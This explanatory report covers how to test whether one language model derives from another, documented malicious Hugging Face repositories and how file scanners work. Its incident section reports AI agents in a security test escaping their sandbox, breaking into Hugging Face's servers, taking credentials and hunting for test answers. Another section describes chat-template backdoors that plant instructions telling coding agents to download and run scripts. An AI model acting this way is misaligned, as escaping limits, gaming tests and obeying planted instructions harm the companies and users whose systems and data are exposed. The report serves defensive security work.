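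NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. On the Hub, signing is optional. Publishers can sign each change to a repository with their own key, and the Hub then marks the change as verified. If a repository is unsigned, the team can record the hashes of the files it tests and compare them with the hashes of the files on its server before each release. This confirms that the team is running the model it tested, but not who made it.

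## Testing whether one model descends from another

The team can't use hashes to check whether Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF descends from Heron-8B-Instruct, because fine-tuning and quantization have changed the weights. It needs a test that still works after such changes. Many other teams need one too, because most repositories on the Hub list no parent model and some list the wrong one.

Some tests compare the weights of two models. Others send both models the same prompts and compare the replies. The team can do either, since it has the files. Someone who can reach a model only through an online service has to rely on the replies.

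### Comparing weights

A derivative's weights usually stay close to its parent's, while separately trained models start from different random numbers and end up far apart. The simplest test subtracts one model's weights from the other's, position by position, and measures the size of the difference. This test requires both models to have the same dimensions, and comparing a quantized copy requires first converting its whole numbers back into ordinary weights.

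The difference between two models is the same size whichever comes first, so it can't show which one is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MoTHer, which uses the difference only to decide which models to link. MoTHer decides which model in each linked pair is the parent by comparing their kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie unusually far from the average.

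A publisher could defeat a position-by-position comparison without changing how the model behaves. Horwitz and colleagues explain that the neurons in a network's hidden layers have no fixed order. If someone swaps two neurons, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the model gives the same replies but its weights no longer line up with the original's.

Comparing too few weights can lead to a false accusation. On 1 January 2026, the head of a Korean start-up claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered its model in a government project that required developers to train from scratch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm weights, which are short lists of numbers that rescale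 the values passing through each layer.

Unrelated lists can easily reach that figure. If two unrelated lists of positive numbers each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity, a common measure, would be about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 96%, because the numbers in both are close to 1. Their correlation would be close to zero, because correlation removes the shared average.

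The next day, Upstage's chief executive called the match a statistical illusion and showed training logs and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model) to about 70 industry and government officials, according to Digital Today. The dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification, as Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*. The accuser's own analysis, *solar vs glm*, concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another. It gives a correlation of about 1.0 for a model derived from GLM and about 0.02 for an independent one. It recommends two sounder methods. HuRef uses the directions of weight vectors, which fine-tuning hardly changes, and REEF compares the models' internal representations of the same text.

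### Comparing replies

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for descent that doesn't require access to the weights. It is based on the observation that a fine-tuned model's continuations of a sentence usually match its parent's more often than an unrelated model's do.

Their prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, written by five commercial language models. One of them is "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The researchers avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish with the same word. Each model supplies only its most likely next token, and the similarity between two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

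μ = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

No fixed value of μ proves descent. In one of the paper's collections, separately trained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, and two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreed on 64%. The researchers therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which have similar abilities but are clearly not its ancestors. For Heron-8B-Helpdesk, good controls would be other general models of about the same size and, if possible, an unrelated customer support model.

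The candidate parent has to beat every control by more than chance would explain. For each control, the researchers run a z-test, which divides the gap between two proportions by the amount that such gaps vary by chance:

z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2m(1 − m)/T)

Here μ is the candidate's agreement with the suspect, μᵢ is the control's, m is the average of the two and T is the number of prompts. z gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models really agreed with the suspect equally often. The researchers accept a 5% risk of error across all comparisons together.

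### A worked comparison

Suppose Heron-8B-Instruct matches the suspect's next token on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest unrelated model matches it on 520. The average match rate is 0.57, so the denominator is √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43/1,000), or 0.0221. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by 0.0221 gives a z of about 4.5 and a one-sided p-value of about 3 in a million.

If the team didn't suspect Heron in particular and tried 1,000 candidate parents one at a time, it would have 1,000 chances of a false match. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates the threshold is 50 in a million, and the Heron result passes. It would still pass with up to about 16,000 candidates, but not with 30,000, where the threshold is 1.7 in a million.

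When there are many candidates, Nikolić and colleagues first find the model, candidate or control, that agrees most with the suspect. If it is a control, they stop. Otherwise they test its lead over each of the other models in a single batch, using the Holm–Bonferroni method. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires each to fall below a threshold, which rises from 5% divided by the number of comparisons for the smallest p-value to 5% for the largest.

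The closest rival always produces the largest p-value, so in this version Heron's p-value of 3 in a million only has to be below 5%. Most other models would match the suspect much less often. A model with the average agreement of 33% would give a z of about 13, which passes even the strictest threshold for 30,000 candidates. Heron's result would fail only if about 16,000 models each matched the suspect on 520 prompts.

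A single other model with a similar number of matches is a more likely problem on the Hub. If another model matched 600 times, z would fall to 0.9, and the test would not identify a parent. An exact copy of Heron-8B-Instruct under a different account would also match 620 times, and the test would again identify no parent. A team that tests many candidates should therefore remove duplicates first.

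(The calculation treats the two results as independent samples, although both models received the same prompts. This can understate the evidence. If both models matched the suspect on the same 400 prompts, for example, a paired test would give a z of 5.4.)

### How often the test was right

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on over 600 models from the Hub, in two collections. The first had ten base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 fine-tunes of them. The second had models with fewer than a billion weights, with 57 base models, 383 known parent–child pairs and 148 models with no known relatives. The table shows precision, the share of the parents named by the test that were correct, and recall, the share of derivatives for which the test found the correct parent.

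| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. Precision falls as the number of prompts grows because a larger sample makes small similarities statistically significant, and some of these have causes other than descent. The p-value accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts. Two models that learned from the same text may agree unusually often on any set of prompts, and correcting for multiple testing does not remove the resulting false positives.

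The choice of controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included models specialized in subjects such as medicine and coding. A medical model can look like the parent of another medical model if all the controls are general-purpose models.

The test does better when the team already suspects a particular parent. Precision was then close to 100%, because a wrong answer counted as a false match only if it was the suspected parent. However, the researchers chose the false parents at random. A real accuser would probably pick a parent that resembles the model being tested, which is a harder case.

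The known answers were also imperfect. When a publisher hadn't declared a model's parent, the researchers sometimes inferred it from the model's name, description or weights, so a few results counted as errors may be correct. Heron-8B has twice as many weights as the largest models they tested.

Queries can be expensive when a model is available only as a paid service. The researchers chose each prompt from 64 candidates, keeping the one that best separated the known models. This reduced the number of queries needed from 3,000 to 500, with about the same accuracy.

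### Looking for shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by comparing their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Two unrelated models may both correctly name the capital of France, but they are less likely to make the same unusual mistake. The method takes its name from the study of old manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy came from which by looking for variants that copyists passed on.

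To build a fingerprint of a candidate parent, the researchers give it 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam-style questions, with the options in four different orders. They keep questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in most of the orders and favors it over the alternatives. An unrelated model must also seldom give that answer. They then give the 40 best questions to the suspected descendant, again in four orders, for a total of 160 replies. The score is the share of replies that repeat the candidate parent's wrong answer.

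Carefully chosen questions distinguish related models from unrelated ones much better than random questions do. On 40 random questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its instruction-tuned derivative 32 times and as Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers count as unrelated, 21 times. On 40 selected questions, it matched the derivative 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B 10 times.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 56 models from the Hub, in seven families of eight. Each family had two candidate parents. They compared each candidate with the other 55 models, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The AUC was 0.967, so a randomly chosen related pair would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of the unrelated pairs (six or seven of 672), the method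 detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%).

When the same researchers reran the 2025 test from Nikolić and colleagues on these pairs, its AUC was 0.556, barely better than guessing. The main cause seems to be the chat template. Base models received plain text, while most of the suspects received the same text inside a template, which changes the first token of a reply. When every model received plain text, the older test's AUC was 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still detected more related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate, 89.8% compared with 81.6% for the best of the older methods. The older test would still be useful to the helpdesk team, which runs the model on its own servers and can skip the template. Stemma is the better choice for a model behind an online service that always adds a template.

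A 1% false alarm rate is acceptable for testing a few candidates but far too high for searching the whole Hub. Suppose researchers find a flaw in Heron-8B, and Northlake wants to find all 1,000 of its undeclared derivatives on the Hub. If the test performed as well as it did in the study, it would detect about 878 of them but also flag about 30,000 unrelated models, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct.

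Reviewing false matches would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The fingerprint takes about four and a half minutes to build and each check takes 38 seconds, so three million checks would need about 32,000 GPU-hours, or $63,000 at $2 an hour. If an expert spent an hour on each of the 30,000 false matches, the review would take 15 years.

Northlake could require a higher score before flagging a model, but the study is too small to show how high. One false alarm among 672 unrelated pairs is a rate of 0.15%, which would still produce about 4,500 false alarms across three million models. Northlake would do better to narrow the search first, for example to models whose dimensions match Heron's, and then compare weights.

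### Rebuilding a family tree

Stemma and the 2025 test can suggest that two models are related, but a high score doesn't show which came first. In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues published TRACE, a method that tries to work out which model descends from which and reconstruct the whole family tree. It doesn't need the models' weights, but it does need the probabilities that each model assigns to a given text, which many inference programs report.

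Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's children inherit much of the increase. If Heron-8B-Helpdesk comes from Heron-8B-Instruct, it should be better than its parent at predicting support tickets but about the same at predicting the conversations used to train the parent. For each task, the researchers average the change in log-probability per token from one model to the other. They score a possible link as follows:

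score = largest change − the greater of (second-largest change, size of the lowest change)

A true parent should produce one large increase and little else. The table uses invented numbers for Heron.

| Possible link | Change on conversations | Change on tickets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-8B-Instruct → Heron-8B-Helpdesk | −0.02 | +0.90 | 0.88 |
| Heron-8B → Heron-8B-Helpdesk | +0.68 | +0.90 | 0.22 |
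| Heron-8B-Helpdesk → Heron-8B-Instruct | +0.02 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

Heron-8B, a grandparent, scores lower because two tasks separate it from the helpdesk model. The reversed link scores lowest because the parent was not trained on the tickets. After scoring every possible link, an algorithm finds the tree with the highest total score.

The researchers built 25 small trees of seven or nine models each. TRACE found the right parent for 74% of the models when it had the actual training examples, and for 56% when it had similar examples that the models had not trained on. A simpler method that linked models by how often their outputs agreed scored 62% and 51% on the same two sets of examples, and treating every model as a direct child of the original scored 32%. On the trees that started from a model with 8 billion weights, Heron's size, TRACE scored 23% without the training examples, which was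 worse than the 33% from treating every model as a direct child.

The hobbyist's tickets are probably private, so the lower figures apply to the team. Testing would also be harder on the Hub, because the researchers supplied the original model, a complete list of fine-tuning tasks and every model in the tree in their main experiments. They also excluded merges.

Comparing weights recovered every link in all 25 trees, but not the direction of descent. The team has the weights, so it should start by comparing them. Identifying the right parent also helps when checking for hidden triggers later, because some detection methods need the base model's weights.

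### Where the tests weaken

Heavy retraining makes a derived model's weights and replies less like its parent's. Nikolić and colleagues argue that few people would retrain a model enough to hide its origin, since doing so would cost nearly as much as training a new one. This is a good argument about hobbyists, but it is weaker for a company with a large computing budget.

If a model is an equal merge of Heron and another model, it may agree with both parents about equally often, and a test that requires one clear best match may fail to identify either parent. The team could still compare the merged model with each suspected parent separately, leaving the other parent out of the controls.

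When a model is distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's outputs, its weights still come from its own base model, so the tests tend to identify the base model rather than the stronger one. Stemma's trial included a version of Mistral trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a relative of Mistral. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (October 2026) covered allegations that the two Chinese companies had trained newer models on an OpenAI model's outputs. Similar replies alone would not prove such a claim, and accusations of this kind rest on account records.

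Shared training data can produce a false match between models with no common ancestor. Two companies that separately build medical models from the same textbooks may end up with models that give very similar replies.

All these results also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. Stemma's questions come from a public set, so a dishonest publisher could train a copied model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions to make this harder.

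Even a correct match can have several explanations. If the start-up's model resembles Heron-8B-Instruct, the start-up may have copied Northlake's model, Northlake may have copied the start-up's, or both may have fine-tuned a third company's model. Release dates and training logs can help decide between these. A match also doesn't show that a copy is faithful, since a quantized file with an added hidden trigger could still pass the test. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only basis for an accusation, because a false accusation can cause legal and reputational harm.

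### Composer 2 and its undeclared base

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing code. The launch materials presented it as Cursor's own and didn't name an outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that within hours a developer named Fynn inspected the responses from Cursor's service and found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The name pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot had released in January. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports instead that the base became known after Kimi employees investigated the model.

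Cursor confirmed that it had built its model on Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said: "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Moonshot said that it was proud of the result and that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later described the Kimi base and its own further training in a paper.

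The evidence in Cursor's case was a leaked name, followed by an admission. A name alone is weak evidence, since a company can call its model anything. If Cursor had changed the name before the launch, outsiders might have had only the model's replies as evidence, and its retraining would have made a match harder to detect.

A similar suspicion arose that month about a model on the Hub. On 17 March the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, with about 700 billion weights. In its announcement, Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but named no base model. Less than a day later, users noticed that the configuration file referred to DeepSeek V3, according to the technology blog Kocpc. That is a good reason to investigate, but it shows only which design the model uses. Rakuten could in principle have trained new weights for it. Unlike Cursor's customers,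 anyone who doubts Rakuten's account can download both models, about 1.4 terabytes each at two bytes per weight, and compare them.

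## Malicious repositories that have been found

Some people publish repositories on Hugging Face to attack whoever downloads them. Security researchers have described several of these attacks in detail.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS published a repository with the same name on the Hub. The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it on 7 May (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

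The model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script to start the model. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader while fetching commands from an outside website. On Windows, these commands installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, this step failed without an error message. Because the commands were stored outside the repository, the attacker could change them without leaving a trace in its version history.

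The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. The names of the accounts that liked it support this, since all but ten follow one of two patterns: 504 consist of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 consist of an adjective, a noun and four digits.

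Nobody knows how many people the attack harmed. *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić) gives a figure of more than 240,000 computers, but that counts every download as a separate machine. Many of the downloads were probably automated, and a real user was in danger only after running the script on Windows. HiddenLayer advises anyone who did so to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it.

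The malicious repository's rank, downloads, likes and documentation all made it look legitimate. The best clue was the account name, Open-OSS, since the genuine model is at openai/privacy-filter. But that name may have looked plausible, because OpenAI had called an earlier family of open models gpt-oss. Following a link from OpenAI's website would have been safer than searching the Hub. Insisting on safetensors files would not have helped, because the malicious code was in a script stored alongside the weights.

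Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery. The repositories had names borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and five of the six claimed to be GGUF copies. People looking for a quantized model expect to get it from an account they don't know, so the unfamiliar name would not have put many of them off.

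### Five models with tampered chat templates

In November 2026 a security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories, roughly the whole Hub, and found five malicious ones. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, a Russian article about the discovery, puts their downloads at 2,428. The total had reached 2,807 by 29 November, when Hugging Face removed them, according to 黃's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. That is an average of about 560 downloads each, while most models on the Hub never reach 200.

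Two new accounts had published the five models. One, Mir2k, uploaded two GGUF models on 14 and 16 November and advertised them as uncensored. 黃 writes that the account used the names of sought-after unreleased models so that people searching for them would find its files.

Both models worked normally in conversation. Each file also contained a Windows program, in a part that the software for running models ignores. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, but it did nothing until someone started it. On 26 November someone using the account changed the chat templates so that the models began every reply with a command that looked like a technical fix. A user who ran the command in a terminal would start the program.

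News reports disagree about when the program was added and how it was started. 黃 says that the files were clean at first, while the Japanese site Gigazine says that they contained the program from the first day, with nothing to start it. Gigazine also suggests that loading the changed template was enough to run the program. 黃 and the Russian article say that the user had to run the command, which is more likely, since a template normally only produces text.

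A team that tested the models on 20 November would have seen ordinary replies, but its result would have been out of date six days later. If the helpdesk had then updated to the new version, the command would have appeared at the top of every draft. An employee would probably have noticed it, but a helpdesk that sent replies automatically would have sent the command to customers.

The other account, timdedid, published three coding models aimed at AI agents. When a conversation contained certain words, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. An agent with access to a terminal could follow it without anyone's approval. Düzgün could not establish what the script did. Fogel and colleagues had warned about template backdoors like these, which could do little harm if the model only drafted text. Models in safetensors format also use templates, so they are open to the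 same attack.

### Smaller cases involving pickle files

Older attacks mostly relied on code hidden in pickle files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on the Hub, both of which gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded them. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), screenshots suggest that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them. They didn't imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new technique. The uploader may have been a researcher, but the code was dangerous to anyone who ran it.

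In March 2026, a repository claimed to hold a Qwen2 language model but contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an outsider control through a reverse shell. The missing weights should have made it easier to spot, but it had 108 downloads in three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some of the Hub's scanners had found no issue and the others had not finished.

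*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository from May 2026 that seemed to hold a test adapter. Ali found it during an automated scan of recent uploads. Its pickle files searched the user's machine for sensitive information and connected to an outside server. The Hub had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Someone who downloads models with a program and never opens the web page could easily miss such a warning.

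### Fake pages and abandoned names

Some attackers use the Hub without offering a model. On 29 and 30 November 2026, the security company JFrog observed fake pages advertising cheats for the online game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports 3,501 hosted applications on Hugging Face, from 175 accounts, and at least 1,559 repositories on the software-sharing site GitHub. The pages led visitors to another website with instructions to paste in a command that installed a password stealer.

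The GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars (the site's version of likes), roughly 200 per repository. Most of the Hugging Face accounts were created the previous year, although all their pages appeared on a single day, so an account's age is weak evidence that its owner is honest. Hugging Face disabled the pages, but JFrog had seen earlier waves and thinks the attackers expect each wave to last only a few days.

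In another case, from January 2026, a fake antivirus app for Android fetched its malicious code from a Hugging Face repository. The attackers changed that repository more than 6,000 times in under a month, and a new one appeared after it was removed, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*. The malware reached victims through the app, so they may never have heard of Hugging Face. Neither campaign was much of a threat to a team choosing a language model, though the JFrog wave also included at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty.

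A more relevant risk for the team is that a correct name can lead to the wrong model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

Suppose another company buys Northlake, moves the Heron models to its own account and deletes Northlake's. The Hub redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so the helpdesk's software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If a stranger then registers the name Northlake and uploads a model called Heron-8B-Instruct, the redirect stops and the software fetches the stranger's model. (If Northlake had deleted its account without moving the models, the software would have failed, which might at least have alerted someone.)

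Saraf and Balassiano found that two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered some of the abandoned names, uploaded models containing their own code and gained access to the machines the services used to run them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names a stranger could claim.

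The researchers did this as a demonstration and removed their code afterwards. Google now checks its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have gone. In September 2025 the researchers said that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. Teams can avoid it by keeping their own copy of a model or specifying an exact version.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

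In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's own systems, which had worked as intended in all the earlier cases. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent that had entered through the software that processes datasets. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that its published software packages were clean. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which let programs act on a user's account.

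Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well they could attack software, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and looked for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

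A fuller account followed on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and some records of searches. (Hugging Face analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, an open model on its own servers, because commercial models had refused to process the attack commands.)

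*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the five datasets were only the customer content involved in the intrusion. The agents also reached an internal database, service credentials, production systems and some of the company's source code. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken full control of one.

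There is good reason to believe the agents left public models alone. They were looking for test answers, and changing a public model would not have helped them get any. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the agents did on both companies' networks. However, the timeline covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and both companies were investigating an incident that embarrassed them. A team that had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could compare them with the current files to determine whether that model was changed.

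According to OpenAI, the agents also found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, all with permission to change files. An attacker who finds such a credential can replace the files in a trusted publisher's repository without breaking into Hugging Face. The new files would appear under the publisher's name, with the repository's existing downloads and likes.

### Relying on one host

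Hugging Face stores the model files and also supplies much of the information people use to judge them, including version histories, scan results and download counts. An attacker who controlled its systems could alter a model and the information about it together. The July intruders had a narrow aim, but others with the same access might have tried to change files that thousands of companies load every day.

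Evidence kept elsewhere would survive such an attack. The helpdesk team could check the files against hashes it recorded earlier, its own copy of the model, a signature in Sigstore's public log, or any copy on the publisher's own website.

Another catalogue may not provide an independent check. Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, all list models from Hugging Face, so a bad model could reach people who have never visited the Hub. For Qwen models, Alibaba's own ModelScope would be a better second source.

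Having one main host also makes malicious models easier to remove. When HiddenLayer reported the fake Privacy Filter, Hugging Face could stop all further downloads from the Hub. If the same models were spread over many sites, researchers would have to find and report each copy. But removing a repository doesn't protect people who already have the files, so HiddenLayer published its warning for them.

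### What the cases say about risk

One well-documented case is enough to prove that an attack is possible. The fake Privacy Filter shows that a model can be malicious even if it is first in the trending list and its documentation looks professional. The November models show that a repository can be unsafe even if it was harmless when someone tested it.

The cases are much less useful for estimating how common attacks are. Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, but this counts only detected attacks. We don't know what share the scan caught. If it caught one in ten, there were 50 malicious repositories, and if it caught one in a hundred, there were 500. The scan also seems to have concentrated on GGUF files and their templates, so it might have missed a separate script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter.

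Counts from different reports can't show a trend. In 2024 JFrog found roughly 100 models that did something harmful or hidden when loaded, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to l33tdawg (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. In 2026 JFrog counted 3,501 fake pages from what it treats as one campaign. Those pages were advertisements for game cheats rather than models, so the two counts don't show how much more dangerous the Hub has become.

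The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. An attacker who wants thousands of victims has to attract attention, and security companies watch Hugging Face's trending list. An attacker who uploads a model for handling support tickets to get into one particular company needs only one download, so the attack might never be reported.

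## File scanners: how they work and how well they do

Hugging Face scans every file that publishers upload, so Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF should already have scan results when the team finds it. According to Hugging Face, each scanned file gets a badge that reads "ok" or "infected", and the repository's page shows a warning if any file fails. A file without a badge may still be queued for scanning, or an error may have occurred during its scan.

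Missing scan results are fairly common. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and the Hub had no valid scan result for 685 of them (7.2%). They inspected all 685 by hand and found nothing malicious, but visitors to the repository pages could not have known that.

### Which scanners run on the Hub

A file's page can show results from five scanners. The table draws on Hugging Face's documentation and on announcements from Cisco, JFrog (2025) and VirusTotal (2025).

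| Scanner | What it examines | What a visitor can see |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco | Every public file, for ordinary malware and for dangerous code in common model formats | Whether it found a problem |
| PickleScan | Pickle files, for the functions they fetch | The list of functions |
| Guardian, from the security company Protect AI | Pickle, Keras (a library for building neural networks) and other formats, for known ways of running code | A label and a report on any problem |
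| JFrog's scanner | Model and configuration files, for embedded code and what it does | A label and the reasons for it |
| VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service | Model files, datasets and related files | A result with a link to a public report |

These five scanners overlap, so two clean results may come from the same check. ClamAV is also one of the antivirus engines inside VirusTotal, and in October 2025 VirusTotal was adding PickleScan and other open-source tools.

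The Hub gives each file one overall label, the most severe that any scanner assigned (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*). A file is marked "Unsafe" if one scanner flags it, even if every other scanner passes it. This catches more malicious files than any single scanner would, but it also raises more false alarms.

Siddiq and colleagues compared five model-sharing platforms in October 2025 and found documented automatic scanning only on Hugging Face. ModelScope, the obvious second source for Alibaba's Qwen models, had none, so a copy from there gives the team another file to compare with the Hub's but not another scan.

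### How a scanner examines a file

PickleScan and similar tools read a pickle file's instructions without running them and note the name of every function the file would import. They then check those names against either a denylist of forbidden functions, such as the one that passes commands to the operating system, or an allowlist of the only functions a file may use.

A denylist can't be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that it would have to cover every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. Fickling, the company's own scanner, uses an allowlist instead. This can cause false alarms, because model files legitimately use many functions from machine-learning libraries and Fickling flags any that the list omits.

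Both kinds of list identify functions by name, which is often not enough to tell whether a use is harmful. Python's `getattr` function, for example, looks up part of an object by name. YOLO models, which find objects in pictures, use it harmlessly to look up their own `forward` method. A malicious file could use it to look up a command that deletes files. A scanner with `getattr` on its denylist flags both uses, and one without it may miss the malicious file.

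Some loading software enforces an allowlist itself and refuses any file that uses something not on it. PyTorch has such a loader, and *SafePickle* (2026) cites an estimate that it stops 15% of the files on Hugging Face from loading. PickleBall, a research tool, creates a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. It blocked all 84 malicious files in one collection but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

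DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, works out what a pickle file would do without fully running it. It first opens the file with the ordinary machine-learning library, so that it examines exactly the instructions a user's computer would run. It then takes over from the library and carries out the routine instructions itself. When an instruction would fetch or call a function that isn't on an allowlist, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack instead of running the instruction, and records the function, its arguments and whatever the file does with the result.

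This record has about 3,000 steps for an average file. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to a function outside the allowlist, which leaves about 400, and gives them to a language model to judge. In one malicious file, it reduced 258 steps to two, which showed the file passing a string of the attacker's code to `eval`, a function that runs text as Python. JFrog describes a similar idea for its scanner, which extracts the code embedded in a file and analyses how the code uses each function.

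The third approach is to load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, which loads a model, gives it invented input (a sequence of tokens, for a language model) and records every request to the operating system, such as opening a file, connecting to a network or starting another program. It also records which step of loading or running the model caused each request, because the machine-learning library makes thousands of harmless requests of its own.

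ModelShield compares the requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It raises an alarm when a model reads a file of passwords and then sends a similar amount of data to another computer, but not when the model only reads the file. Running the models as well as loading them was important because 19 of the 41 malicious models ModelShield found on the Hub did nothing harmful until someone used them.

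Watching a model run can also miss malicious code, because the code may wait for a particular date or input, or may need Windows when the test machine runs Linux. ModelShield's published list of formats includes safetensors but not GGUF, so the tool wouldn't help with the helpdesk team's file.

### "Unsafe", "suspicious" and "malicious"

Because code in a model file is often harmless, scanners differ in how they label it. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that the company's scanner, Guardian, treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe whatever its purpose, and reports such risks as "suspicious" even without evidence of an attack. The company reasons that harmful code can look innocent, so a scanner should not rely on guessing the author's intent.

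This is sensible for a user who can choose another file, but the label also covers many harmless models. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" in March 2025, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that people were learning to ignore the label.

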